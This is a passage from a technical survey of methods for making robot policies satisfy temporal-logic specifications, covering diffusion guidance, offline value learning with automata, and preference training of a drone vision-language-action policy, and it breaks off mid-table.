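In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target pose. Both versions of LTLDoG raised compliance with an avoidance rule from 34.8% to 85.6%, but the block's final overlap with the target fell from 0.94 to 0.89 with LTLDoG-S and 0.84 with LTLDoG-R. On new formulas that specify an order, compliance was 30.7% without guidance, 43.0% with LTLDoG-S and 66.0% with LTLDoG-R. The benchmark's 206 demonstrations contained too few different ways of moving the block to get these results, so Feng and colleagues expanded them to 6,686 by rotating and flipping them and by running a pretrained policy.

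Feng and colleagues also tested LTLDoG-S on a four-legged robot in a lab and an office, after training on simulated walks to random goals. In 96 trials, split between the guided and unguided models, guided plans led to satisfying runs 91.67% of the time in the lab and 95.83% in the office, while unguided plans never did. For these trials, they picked a feasible sample for each formula. Among all the trajectories generated in simulation, 85.8% satisfied their formulas, and only 66.7% did for the office tasks about order. The real trials are therefore good evidence that the robot can follow a suitable plan, but not that guidance reliably produces one.

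### When the formula asks for rare behaviour

The main objection to guidance is that it pushes samples into regions where the model has had little training. Suppose the data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the rule requires a value above 3. Only 0.135% of the data satisfy the rule, or 13 to 14 examples in 10,000. An ideal sampler would stay close to 3, because values above 3 average 3.28.

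Guidance with a robustness of x − 3 and a weight λ multiplies the original standard normal density by a factor proportional to e^(λx), which gives a normal distribution centred on λ.

| Weight λ | Centre of the samples | Samples that comply | Training data beyond the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 0.135% |
| 5 | 5 | 97.7% | about 0.00003% |

Most samples violate the specification when the weight is small, and a large weight moves them to where there are almost no data. The table also assumes a perfect score, whereas a real network has to extrapolate at a value of 5 and could make large errors there. Giving no reward for a margin above zero would prevent the overshoot, but then only 42% of samples would comply at a weight of 5, and 84% at a weight of 20.

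For a robot, this is a choice between satisfying the formula and staying physically feasible. Recorded motion is feasible because a robot carried it out. A sample unlike any recording may satisfy the formula by passing through a wall or jumping between two points. Feng and colleagues suspect this is why LTLDoG-S sometimes produces infeasible paths, since its gradient depends on distances and not on what the robot can do. LTLDoG-R's guide learns from noisy versions of real trajectories, which may keep its corrections closer to the real ones.

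In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection and partly test it. Their guidance method searches for an initial noise sample that leads to a robust trajectory. With generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model, the noise it found was much less likely than the noise behind ordinary compliant samples, especially in a drone task, but with diffusion models the difference was small. The diffusion models were tiny and used only six denoising steps, so this is weak evidence that larger ones avoid the problem.

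### Composing short segments

A whole trajectory can be rare even if every part of it is common. If each recorded run has an independent 10% chance of reaching each of three places on time, only 0.1% of runs reach all three on time. Yet the dataset may contain many examples of travel between any two of them.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Trajectory Planning for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, use this to plan for new formulas. One of their maze tasks is

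F[0,35]( A ∧ F[35,45]( B ∧ F[10,30] C ) ) ∧ G[0,110]( ¬D ∧ ¬E ).

The robot must reach A within 35 steps, B 35 to 45 steps later, and C 10 to 30 steps after that, while always avoiding D and E. The program splits this task into three timed subgoals and two conditions that must hold throughout.

The program then searches for a schedule. A small network, trained on the same recordings as the diffusion model, predicts the travel time between two points. If it predicts 20 steps to a point in A, the program schedules A at step 20, so B must come between steps 55 and 65. If the trip to B takes 30 steps, the robot could arrive at step 50, but the program schedules the arrival for step 55. C must then come between steps 65 and 85. If no point in C is close enough, the search backtracks and tries another point or order.

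Finally, the diffusion model generates a segment between each pair of neighbouring waypoints. The program resets the segment's endpoints to the waypoints after every denoising step, and *SafeDiffuser*'s method enforces the conditions about D and E. The joined trajectory in this example had a robustness of 0.180 when planned and 0.115 when executed.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the search finds a schedule and the segments meet their conditions, the planned trajectory satisfies the formula. The proof doesn't cover whether the robot can follow that trajectory, so they executed the plans and compared the results with those of robustness guidance in the style of CTG. On three simple types of task, their method succeeded 91–97% of the time in the smallest maze, compared with 32–80% for the guidance, and 79–92% of the time in the largest, compared with 17–35%. Planning in the largest maze took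 3–6 seconds instead of 55–136. Across all nine types of task, their method's success rate was at least 69% in the mazes, over 84% for a robot arm and over 60% for a four-legged robot.

These rates are somewhat optimistic because Liu and colleagues used their own scheduler to decide which random tasks were feasible. In a separate environment where an exact method could check feasibility, the scheduler found a solution for more than 80% of feasible tasks. The comparison still strongly suggests that guiding one long trajectory is the wrong approach for timed sequences.

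The program misses some solutions because of how it treats "or". For example, it replaces "always in corridor 1 or corridor 2" with "always in corridor 1, or always in corridor 2", which rules out moving from one to the other. *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection* (Ye, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a heuristic and a transformer to choose between such alternatives. The transformer takes the map as input, so the planner can also handle new maps without retraining.

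### Projecting samples onto the constraint

A sampler can force each sample back into the permitted region instead of rewarding compliance. *SafeDiffuser* does this during denoising, but some points can get stuck at the edge of an obstacle while their neighbours pass on the other side, which would explain the jumps in its maze plans. It proposes relaxed and time-varying constraints to free these points. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the method is more useful on short segments, where the waypoints already determine the route.

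*D-SafeMPC* (2026) also addresses the problem that diffusion samples can be unsafe or physically infeasible. It combines guided diffusion with model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next stretch of motion using a model of the robot. The method handles safety constraints rather than temporal logic.

Giacomarra and colleagues restrict the initial noise instead. They start from noise that leads to a compliant trajectory and expand a box around it for as long as a verification program can prove that every point in the box also leads to one. Sampling only from these boxes gave 100% compliance in every completed test, compared with 56% to 100% for ordinary guidance with diffusion models. The proof covers the generated trajectory from a particular starting situation. Each verification took about two hours with a diffusion model and about two minutes with a generative adversarial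 network. The adversarial version also worked on the three-dimensional drone task, but the diffusion version was too slow for it and is far from practical for the large diffusion models that robots now use.

### Searching over samples, and teams of robots

If some guided samples comply with the specification and a program can check them exactly, the program can keep sampling until one passes. Resampling matters most with several robots. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier guided planners succeed 50% to 80% of the time with one robot. Even at 80%, the chance that 32 independent plans would all comply on the first attempt is less than 0.1%.

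Eappen and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 10,000 simulated trajectories of a single car-like robot visiting three regions in order. At test time, the model denoises plans for a team of robots together, and each robot can have its own formula. Guidance combines the gradient of the robustness with a penalty for plans that are hard for the robots to follow. The program calculates this penalty by simulating the team's collision-avoidance controller and measuring how far the robots stray from their plans. The simulation is slow, so the program runs it only in roughly the last fifth of the 256 denoising steps. The program then draws eight candidate plans for the team, freezes the plan of every robot that satisfies its formula, and resamples the others up to 40 times.

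With 32 robots, at least 84% of runs satisfied every formula without a collision. A conventional planner that ignored the other robots averaged 64%, though its paths were shorter. The guided plans also varied more. When 16 robots shared a formula, they mostly took separate routes, while an earlier learned planner sent up to half of them along similar ones.

Reducing the penalty's weight to a thousandth lowered the success rate with 32 robots only from about 92% to 90%, and cut planning time by 62%. Most of the remaining failures were collisions, and few came from plans that violated their formulas. With 128 robots on a larger map, only 42% of robots stayed safe, compared with 95% in the 32-robot tests.

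Resampling therefore solved most of the problem of planning trajectories that satisfy the formula, but under favourable conditions. The training trajectories covered the area where the new goals would appear, most tests had no obstacles, and the planner had an accurate model of the robots. Resampling would not help if the model never generated a suitable trajectory.

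## Learning values offline for the stages of a formula

If no recorded run satisfies a formula, filtered cloning has nothing to copy, and a generative model may never sample a satisfying trajectory. The recordings may still contain every part of such a trajectory. A value function can use those parts because it estimates how well a run could continue from each state, including continuations from other recordings.

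Methods usually learn values for the stages of a formula on the product of the environment and an automaton. The survey by Manganaris and colleagues traces reinforcement learning on such products back to 2014.

### Joining runs for "reach b, then c"

Imagine a corridor with positions a, b, d and c in that order, and a dead end that branches off at d. A robot at a has to reach b and then c:

F( b ∧ F c ).

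Some recorded runs go from a through b and stop at d. Others start at d, and half of these go to c and the other half turn into the dead end. No run visits b and then c, so filtered cloning has no data. An ordinary clone would reach d and then turn into the dead end half the time.

The automaton has two stages before completion: "b pending" until the robot reaches b, and "c pending" afterwards. In the product, a state consists of the robot's position and the stage. Each action changes the position as usual, and the automaton updates the stage according to the new position. Completing the formula gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

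The runs that start at d never visited b, so their steps to c earned no reward because b was still pending. But the robot moves the same way at either stage, and the automaton's rules are known, so a program can relabel the data by adding a copy of each step at the other stage, with the reward it would have earned there. In its copy, the step from d to c completes the formula.

The learner then repeats the Q-value update from the background section, here with a discount factor of 0.9.

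| Position, stage and action | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, c pending: go to c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d, c pending: go to the dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c pending: go to d | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a, b pending: go to b | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| d, b pending: go to c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After three rounds, the value has passed back to the first step, although no recording contains the whole route. A policy that picks the highest value always goes from d to c once the robot has visited b. The state has to include the stage because going to c is worthless if the robot has skipped b, as the last row shows.

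### What relabelling costs

*Reward Machines* (2020) calls the copies counterfactual experiences. If an agent has to bring coffee to an office and arrives without any, the copy shows what the same step would have achieved with coffee. Q-learning with these copies still converges to an optimal policy, and adding them to the simplest form of Q-learning takes two lines of code.

The main drawback is the number of stages. If a robot has to visit n places in any order, the automaton needs a stage for each set of places already visited, or 2ⁿ stages in total. With ten places, each recorded step has 1,024 versions. A program can sample from these instead of storing them all, but the network still has to learn how the values differ between stages.

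Relabelling also assumes that the stage doesn't affect the robot's motion. If reaching b means picking up a heavy load, and the recorded state leaves out the load, relabelling would treat a step made with an empty gripper as a step made with the load, and the copy would be wrong.

### Rewards for progress

A single reward at the end of a task can be too little to learn from. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) trained simulated robots online on LTL tasks and gave failed attempts credit for the subgoals they had reached. Without that credit, average success fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

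A fixed bonus for each stage can distort the task, because a robot might take a quick route to b from which it can't reach c. Potential-based shaping avoids this by adding

γ · Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

to each reward, where Φ is the designer's measure of progress. As *RM-VLM* (2026) notes, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

In the corridor, let Φ be 0.5 while c is pending and 0 otherwise. The step from a to b earns 0.45, the step from b to d earns −0.05, and the step from d to c earns 0.5 instead of 1. The discounted total is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.81, the same as before. A robot that reaches b and then waits there forever loses 0.05 at every step, and the discounted losses exactly cancel the 0.45 it earned by reaching b.

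Progress rewards encourage an online agent to explore in useful directions and give it information about early steps sooner. An offline learner doesn't explore, so it gets only the second benefit.

### Actions that the data don't contain

The corridor table lists only recorded actions, but the maximum in the update also includes unfamiliar actions, whose values the network may overestimate. Suppose ten unfamiliar actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will average about 0.31. The update then passes this overestimate back to earlier states, where the policy may give up a real route to c for a shortcut that doesn't exist.

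An offline method can lower the values of unfamiliar actions, keep the policy close to recorded ones, or avoid evaluating unfamiliar actions at all. Implicit Q-learning, as described in *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025), takes the third approach. It estimates the value V of a state from recorded actions only, and penalises V more for being below an action's value than for being above it.

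At d, with c pending, the two recorded actions are worth 1 and 0 and are equally common. The method minimises

κ(1 − V)² + (1 − κ)V²,

and the minimum is at V = κ. With κ = 0.5, V is the plain average, which is what an ordinary clone would achieve on average. With κ = 0.9, it is 0.9, close to the true maximum of 1. Park and colleagues warn that when good choices are rare in the data, κ has to be higher, which can make training unstable.

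Most offline methods stay within the dataset's distribution of states and actions, according to *ASTRO* (2025). This restriction still permits stitching, because every step of the joined route is in the data, but it rules out any route with even one missing step, including routes that would have worked.

### Options from a diffusion model

*Diffusion Meets Options* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024) combines value learning with a diffusion model in a system called DOPPLER. The robot chooses between options, which are short trajectories of k steps. The diffusion model learns from the recordings and generates options that start at the robot's current state. Because these options resemble recorded motion, the value function seldom has to evaluate unfamiliar behaviour.

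After each step, DOPPLER rewrites the formula to keep only the remaining requirement, instead of using an automaton. When the robot visits b, F(b ∧ F c) becomes F c, and when it then visits c, F c becomes "true". The reward is 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false, for example because the robot entered a region too early. Training repeats the following steps.

1. Sample a k-step segment from the dataset, and independently sample a training formula or the remainder of one.
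2. Rewrite the formula along the segment and add up the discounted rewards, r.
3. Generate several options from the segment's last state, and find the one with the highest value for the rewritten formula.
4. Move the value of the original segment towards r + γᵏ times that highest value.

The first step is to relabel the data, because any segment can occur with any formula at any stage. A graph neural network encodes the formula, so one value function works for many formulas. At test time, the robot follows the option with the highest value, then rewrites the formula and chooses again.

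A small batch of sampled options may all go the same way. If only 5% of samples take a necessary turn, all 20 samples in an independent batch miss it 36% of the time. Feng and colleagues therefore push the samples apart during denoising. They compute a matrix of similarities between samples and follow the gradient that increases its determinant. For two samples with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it rises from 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 to 1 at a similarity of 0.

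### How DOPPLER compares with guidance

Feng and colleagues compared DOPPLER with LTLDoG, their earlier guidance method, on formulas about visiting and avoiding regions in order. The table gives satisfaction rates, and the maze figures are for planned trajectories on training formulas.

| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | Push-T, training formulas | Push-T, test formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
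| Diffusion model without the formula | 15.0% | 13.5% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| LTLDoG-S | 77.9% | 73.8% | 28.7% | 38.9% |
| LTLDoG-R | 51.8% | 66.9% | 71.9% | 62.9% |
| DOPPLER | 95.3% | 95.4% | 87.4% | 94.1% |

In Push-T, DOPPLER also had the best block manipulation score on test formulas, at 0.432 against at most 0.385 for the others. Its satisfaction rate was higher on test formulas, probably because they were easier, since the model without the formula also did better on them. There were only 36 formulas in total.

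Even without the step that pushes samples apart, DOPPLER satisfied the test formulas in 88.4% of executed runs in the large maze, compared with 39.0% for LTLDoG-R. Adding that step shortened successful runs from 647 to 517 steps on average. Feng and colleagues also tried guiding the diffusion model with the gradient of the value function instead of choosing between ordinary samples, but successful runs then took 906 steps. They suspect that the gradient conflicts with the denoising updates.

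This is strong evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the value function contributes. DOPPLER also replans and can run for as long as necessary, while LTLDoG follows a single trajectory of fixed length. A fairer test of value learning would compare DOPPLER with a guidance method that also replans.

The trials on a four-legged robot show how much replanning may matter. In the lab, the robot had to avoid a table until it reached a screen, then avoid the kitchen until it reached the door. The office task had the same structure. In half of the trials, someone picked up the robot mid-run and put it down elsewhere.

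| Room | Method | Undisturbed | Moved during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | LTLDoG | 70% | 45% |
| Lab | DOPPLER | 95% | 95% |
| Office | LTLDoG | 30% | 15% |
| Office | DOPPLER | 95% | 85% |

Each method had 80 trials in total, and a rate of 95% means one failure in about 20. DOPPLER's failures typically happened in places unlike the training data, where the diffusion model had trouble generating a valid option. Feng and colleagues acknowledge more generally that DOPPLER may not find a suitable option if the dataset lacks the fragments that a formula requires.

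### Runs that never quite meet

In the corridor, the recorded runs share the exact position d. On a real robot with many joints and cameras, two runs almost never pass through exactly the same state. The network has to learn which states are similar enough that a run could continue the same way from either.

In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) question whether stitching comes from backward value updates. They trained agents to carry boxes from one quarter of a grid to a neighbouring quarter, then tested them on carrying boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. Agents that learned values from the complete outcomes of their runs also stitched in some tests, although agents that used backward updates did slightly better. Enlarging the network made a larger difference than the choice of update.

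Stitching also broke down quickly as the number of boxes grew. An agent might leave one box in the intermediate quarter while carrying another to the goal, a situation that never occurred in training. Formulas about several objects are likely to cause the same problem. The agents in these tests collected their own data online, so the results may not apply to a fixed dataset, but they suggest that a large cloned policy could stitch better than the corridor example implies.

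### Errors over many stages

Errors accumulate in value learning because each update copies the error in the next state's value and may add its own. If every update overstates the value by 1%, the value 100 steps before the end is 2.7 times its true value. With options of 20 steps, the same 100 steps take only five updates, and the value is about 5% too high.

Longer options reduce the number of updates only by a constant factor, as Park and colleagues point out for similar methods. Their alternative, transitive RL, learns how quickly the robot can get from any state to any other. If the shortest route from s to g takes d steps, the value is γᵈ, so the value of two consecutive trips is the product of their values. For example, a trip of 20 steps followed by one of 30 has the value γ²⁰ · γ³⁰ = γ⁵⁰. By joining trips of equal length, the learner could at best go from single steps to a 512-step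 trip in nine rounds. *PathBridger* (2026) notes that in a deterministic environment this product never exceeds the true value of getting from the start to the goal, and equals it if the intermediate state is on a shortest route.

Searching over all possible intermediate states would bring back overestimation, so Park and colleagues combine trips only within a single recorded run. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated robot tasks of over 1,000 steps. But no run in the corridor dataset contains both a and c, so this rule would never directly update the value of getting from a to c. A planner would have to multiply the values of the separate trips, using the formula to decide which trips it needs.

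The planner by Ye and colleagues divides the work similarly. Like the planner that composes short diffusion segments, it uses predicted travel times to judge whether each subgoal is reachable in time. Ye and colleagues train the network that predicts these times with ordinary regression plus a ranking loss. If two recorded trips took 20 and 30 steps and the network predicts 26 and 25, the ranking loss penalises the reversed order. They call this training transitive RL, although it doesn't combine the values of shorter trips.

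In tests on new maps, the planner succeeded in 47.8% to 76.5% of runs. It beat a baseline in five of six settings, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The baseline was the same planner without its method for choosing between the alternatives in an "or", so the gain provides no evidence about the ranking loss.

DOPPLER's high success rates suggest that accumulated errors are manageable for formulas with a few ordered visits. Feng and colleagues averaged their results over formulas, so it is unclear how quickly success falls as the number of stages grows.

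### When there is no progress to reward

The formula "always avoid the unsafe region" has no stages to complete. Its automaton stays in the same state until a violation, so a robot that stays safe earns no progress reward. Feng and colleagues restrict DOPPLER to formulas that a finite run can complete, such as "avoid the table until you reach the screen".

A penalty for violations helps, but the reward for finishing sooner can outweigh it. Suppose a safe route takes 40 steps, while a shortcut takes 10 but has a 20% chance of a violation at step 5. With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1 for a violation, the safe route is worth about 0.30 and the shortcut about 0.42. A policy that maximises these values would take the shortcut and violate the formula in a fifth of its runs, even if the values were learned perfectly.

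*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a workshop paper by Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, compares avoidance alone with avoidance plus a goal. Their method uses a training penalty instead of a value function. The network samples trajectories in a form that allows gradients to pass through, and a differentiable version of the automaton computes the probability P that they satisfy the formula. The loss is

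α · (−log P) + (1 − α) · (supervised loss).

They applied this to a Decision Transformer and to a Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states and rewards as well as actions. The Decision Transformer predicts only actions, so it also needed a learned model of the environment. They tested on a grid with bombs and goals, and the table shows results with the best weight α for each formula.

| Model | Formula in training | Reached a goal | Hit a bomb |
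|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | none | 0% | 100% |
| Decision Transformer | always avoid bombs | 50% | 0% |
| Decision Transformer | avoid bombs and reach a goal | 100% | 0% |
| Trajectory Transformer | none | 1.8% | 64.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer | always avoid bombs | 2.7% | 47.0% |
| Trajectory Transformer | avoid bombs and reach a goal | 4.7% | 65.0% |

The Decision Transformer learned to avoid bombs without reliably reaching a goal, and its average reward was slightly lower than without the formula. Avoidance was therefore easy to train but not useful without a goal. These results come from only two or three training runs. With the Trajectory Transformer, adding the goal to the formula removed the improvement in safety, possibly because the model so rarely reached a goal that avoiding a bomb hardly changed the probability of satisfying the whole formula.

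Both problems are reasons to separate safety from progress. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris and colleagues learn a second value function for the lowest safety margin in the rest of the run, which is the same quantity as SDT's suffix. A program can't update this quantity forwards during a run, but value learning works backwards, which makes the calculation simple. Apart from a discount that fades during training, each update takes the smaller of the current margin and the next state's safety value. Among the actions with a positive safety value, the policy chooses the one with the best prospects of progress.

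On tasks with safety requirements, this method succeeded in 75.4% of runs. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the minimum with the usual sum of costs, the success rate fell to 4.6%. Another method, which applied a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step, succeeded in at most 15% of runs on any of these tasks. An agent can therefore learn an "always avoid" requirement while also learning to make progress, if the requirement has its own value function.

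All of these robots trained online for five million steps per task, so they could correct their safety estimates by trial and error. If an offline learner overestimates the safety of an unfamiliar action, the robot may violate the requirement the first time it takes that action.

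## Whether satisfying demonstrations are enough

An offline learner can learn about violations only from the recordings, because it can't commit any itself. Researchers disagree about whether it needs to learn about them. Meng and Fan trained TeLoGraF only on trajectories that satisfy their formulas. Others add robustness to the training loss. A newer approach trains the policy to prefer satisfying runs over violating ones.

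In principle, satisfying runs are enough if actions have predictable effects. A policy that saw the whole history and perfectly reproduced the distribution of satisfying runs would never violate the formula, because no run in that distribution does. The dispute is about whether satisfying runs are enough when data is limited and policies are imperfect. A satisfying run has many features unrelated to the formula, and a policy trained by imitation has no information about which features mattered.

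Wang and colleagues compared all three approaches in their Logic-VLA experiments, starting each one from the same drone policy.

### One set of flights, many formulas

The starting policy is an existing VLA called π0.5, fine-tuned on the 3,000 warehouse flights. The flights cover six tasks in ten warehouses, and each task is to reach several regions in order. The policy receives images from a camera on the drone and another in the room. It outputs 40 target positions, enough for four seconds of flight, and then receives new images.

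None of the flights came with a formula. Wang and colleagues generated a bank of random formulas from templates, each combining thresholds on the drone's x, y or z coordinate. A formula of this kind is

F[0,100] G[0,20] (z ≥ 2),

which requires the drone to reach a height of 2 within 100 steps and stay at least that high for the next 20. A monitor, which is a program that computes robustness, then checked the formulas against the recorded flights.

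A flight that violates one formula often satisfies another, so the same recordings provided both good and bad examples, and no deliberately bad flights were needed. Wang and colleagues grouped flights that had the same task, warehouse and formula and started from similar positions. This gave them 8,886 examples of a flight satisfying a formula across 1,224 formulas, or about seven per formula. For 6,754 of these examples, the group also contained a flight that clearly violated the formula. Matching the satisfying flights with the violating ones produced 13,494 pairs.

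### Training on pairs

The formula enters the policy through a syntax-graph encoder like TeLoGraF's. Before training the policy, Wang and colleagues trained the encoder to help a network predict robustness from a formula and a flight. The network's target was tanh(ρ/c), which squeezes the robustness into the range from −1 to 1. Predicting it well requires the encoder to represent the thresholds, the time bounds and how the parts of the formula combine. The VLA then reads the encoder's output as extra tokens after the images and the instruction.

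Policy training has two stages. The first is ordinary imitation of the satisfying flights, with the formula as an input. The second starts from the resulting policy, keeps a frozen copy as a reference, and trains on the pairs.

Preference training normally compares how likely the policy is to produce each of two outputs. This is expensive to calculate for a flow-matching model, so Wang and colleagues use its training loss as a substitute, since a lower loss roughly means a more likely action. *FlowPRO* (2026), a method for training VLAs on preferences without formulas, makes the same substitution. Let ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ be the policy's losses on the satisfying and violating flights, averaged over several stretches of each flight. The preference margin is

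Δ = β [ (ℓ⁺_ref − ℓ⁺) − (ℓ⁻_ref − ℓ⁻) ],

where "ref" marks the frozen copy and β sets the scale. The margin grows when the policy improves on the satisfying flight relative to the violating one. The objective, adapted from a method called identity preference optimisation, penalises the distance between Δ and a fixed target. The better-known direct preference optimisation (DPO) always rewards a larger margin.

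A policy can reach the target in a bad way, as these invented numbers show for β = 10 and a target of 1.

| | Loss on satisfying flight | Loss on violating flight | Margin Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.28 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Policy B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 1 |

Policy B has become worse at producing both flights, but it has the same margin as policy A because it worsened more on the violating flight. Wang and colleagues therefore add an anchor, max(0, ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁺_ref), which penalises policy B by 0.05 times a weight and does not penalise policy A. *FlowPRO* similarly keeps an imitation term for the preferred actions.

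### Satisfaction and task success

Wang and colleagues tested each policy on formulas from training, on formulas with the same structures but new numbers, and on formulas with three structures absent from training. Each cell gives the satisfaction rate, then the share of runs that reached the task's regions in the right order.

| Method | Formulas from training | New numbers | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
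| Starting policy, no formula | 41.3% / 90.5% | 50.0% / 93.9% | 56.8% / 89.3% |
| Imitation of satisfying flights | 61.7% / 87.2% | 59.5% / 91.2% | 64.5% / 85.2% |
| Imitation plus robustness maximisation | 76.2% / 68.5% | 71.1% / 75.9% | 77.5% / 68.6% |
| The same, with double the robustness weight | 78.8% / 45.0% | 72.1% / 47.4% | 81.8% / 42.0% |
| Imitation, then preferences | 82.0% / 89.0% | 74.8% / 92.2% | 82.0% / 87.5% |

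Preference training and robustness maximisation differ mainly in task success. Preference training has only a small lead in satisfaction. With new structures, it leads the double-weight version by 0.2 percentage points, or about one run in 560.

A user needs a policy that satisfies the formula and completes the task in the same run. Wang and colleagues report the two rates separately, but these rates limit what the combined rate can be. On formulas from training, at least 71.0% of the preference-trained policy's runs must have done both, because at most 18.0% failed to satisfy the formula and at most 11.0% failed to complete the task. No other method can have exceeded 68.5%. By the same reasoning, preference training also leads on formulas with new structures, at 69.5% or more against 68.6% or less. On formulas with new numbers, the possible ranges overlap, so its lead is likely but not certain.

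Imitation also helped less on new formulas. It raised satisfaction by 20.4 points on training formulas, but by only 9.5 on formulas with new numbers and 7.7 on those with new structures. Preferences added another 20.3, 15.3 and 17.5 points respectively. With about seven satisfying flights per formula, the model may have partly memorised which flights go with which formula during imitation, and learned something more general from the preference pairs.

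### Why maximising robustness damages the task

The robustness-maximising policies trained on

L = L_imitation − λ · ρ̃,

where ρ̃ is the smoothed robustness of the trajectory. This loss has no point at which the margin is large enough. Suppose the drone has to stay above a height of 2, and the task's target is at 2.5. Flying through the target satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.5. Flying at 4 gives a margin of 2 and misses the target. The loss rewards this increase of 1.5 exactly as much as an increase from −1 to 0.5, although only the second turns a violation into a success.

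The measured robustness fits this explanation. On formulas from training, maximisation averaged 1.62 with the normal weight and 2.33 with the double weight. Preference training averaged only 0.81 but satisfied the formula more often. Its worst run had a robustness of −1.62, while both maximising policies had runs below −5. Maximisation therefore widened margins in runs that already complied but left some bad failures. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the lost task success to changing behaviour more than the formula requires.

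However, maximising robustness without limit is the least favourable way to put it in a loss. Innes and Ramamoorthy's penalty stops at zero once the formula holds, and Leung and Pavone gave only 1% weight to any further margin. Wang and colleagues tested neither approach. Their preference objective also has a fixed target, so part of its advantage may come from having a stopping point and not from the violating flights. The experiment is good evidence against unlimited maximisation, but a capped penalty could do much better.

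### How much the violations contribute

The imitation policy did learn from violations through its encoder, which was trained to predict robustness, including negative values, before imitation began. When Wang and colleagues started from a random encoder instead, so that the policy learned from satisfying demonstrations alone, imitation reached only 46.7% on formulas from training and 53.0% on formulas with new numbers. These results are just 5.4 and 3.0 points above those of a policy that receives no formula. A randomly initialised encoder might catch up with more data.

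Another ablation removed the encoder and wrote the formula into the instruction as text, but kept both training stages. This policy satisfied the formula in 66.5% of runs on formulas from training and 70.1% on formulas with new numbers, less than the graph version but more than the graph version trained only by imitation. On new numbers, adding preference training to the text version helped more than switching to the pretrained graph encoder without preference training.

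I would still be cautious about crediting the whole gain to violations.

 

The preference-trained policy had a second stage of training that the imitation policy did not, and no baseline received extra imitation training instead. The pairs also contain a possible shortcut. When the program scores a violating flight, it combines that flight's actions with the camera images from the satisfying flight. The actions are absolute positions, so if the two drones have drifted apart, the policy can learn to reject the violating actions because they don't fit the images. The higher satisfaction rates on new formulas suggest the policy learned more than this shortcut, but they don't show how much more.

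### What the drone tests leave out

About 18% of runs still violated the formula when it was familiar or had a new structure, and about 25% did when it had new numbers. Some of these failures may persist whatever the training data, because the policy Wang and colleagues define acts on the current observation. That observation may not show how long the drone has been flying or whether it has already made a required visit.

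The tests were all in simulation, where the program moved the drone by updating its position directly. All the predicates concerned the drone's own coordinates. Wang and colleagues motivate the method with the example of keeping a distance from a table, which would also require the policy to locate the table from images. The new structures came from only three templates, built from the same operators as the other 87. Liu, Sun and colleagues adapted Logic-VLA to a robot-arm benchmark and found that it trailed their own model by 8.1 points on sequences of five tasks, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of preferences.

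### Language models and model checkers

The same dispute arose earlier over language models that write plans for robots. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2, an open language model, for the steps of driving tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. A program converted each answer into an automaton and combined it with a model of the junction. A model checker then tested the combined model against 15 traffic rules by examining every course of events it allows.

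In one answer, the car checked for traffic from the left, waited for pedestrians and then turned. The model checker found that the light could turn red and another car could arrive during the wait. A person reading the plan could easily miss this.

For each pair of answers to the same task, Yang and colleagues preferred the one that satisfied more rules. Training on about 3,000 pairs with DPO raised the share of rules satisfied from 60% to above 90%. They did not compare this with imitating the best answers. Counting rules treats them as equally important, and the preferred answer may still break some. One rule only requires the car to stop eventually after a pedestrian appears, so a car could comply by stopping after it had driven past the pedestrian.

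A year later, *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) dropped the rankings and fine-tuned a newer model only on plans that passed every check. Training on 100 such plans raised the probability of satisfying the driving rules by more than 50 percentage points, to nearly 100%. On other robots with different rules, the probability rose by an average of 30 points. The paper argues that supervised learning needs fewer examples than ranking and converges faster. But on the driving tasks, a single correct example in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning, so the model may have needed little more than a cue to use the right pattern.

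Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, tried both imitation and preference training. They used a model checker to label 400 plans and trained a small network on the labels to estimate whether a new plan complies with a rule written in ordinary language. They then either imitated the plans that the network rated with high confidence or trained on pairs of plans that it had ranked. Both methods improved compliance by 10% to 20% over their baselines. Preference training converged in 120 steps instead of 175, but the full training run took about 51 minutes instead of 8. Yang and colleagues recommend preference training when a task has several correct answers, which is usually true of robot motion.

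### Choosing better demonstrations

The strongest evidence for satisfying examples comes from *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models to write plans as sequences of symbolic actions. A typical rule for these plans is that one nut must be tightened before another. The study compared three training sets of equal size, all containing only correct plans.

| Training plans | Success | Reached the goal | Share of goal-reaching plans that broke the rule |
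|---|---|---|---|
| Problems without rules | 3.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
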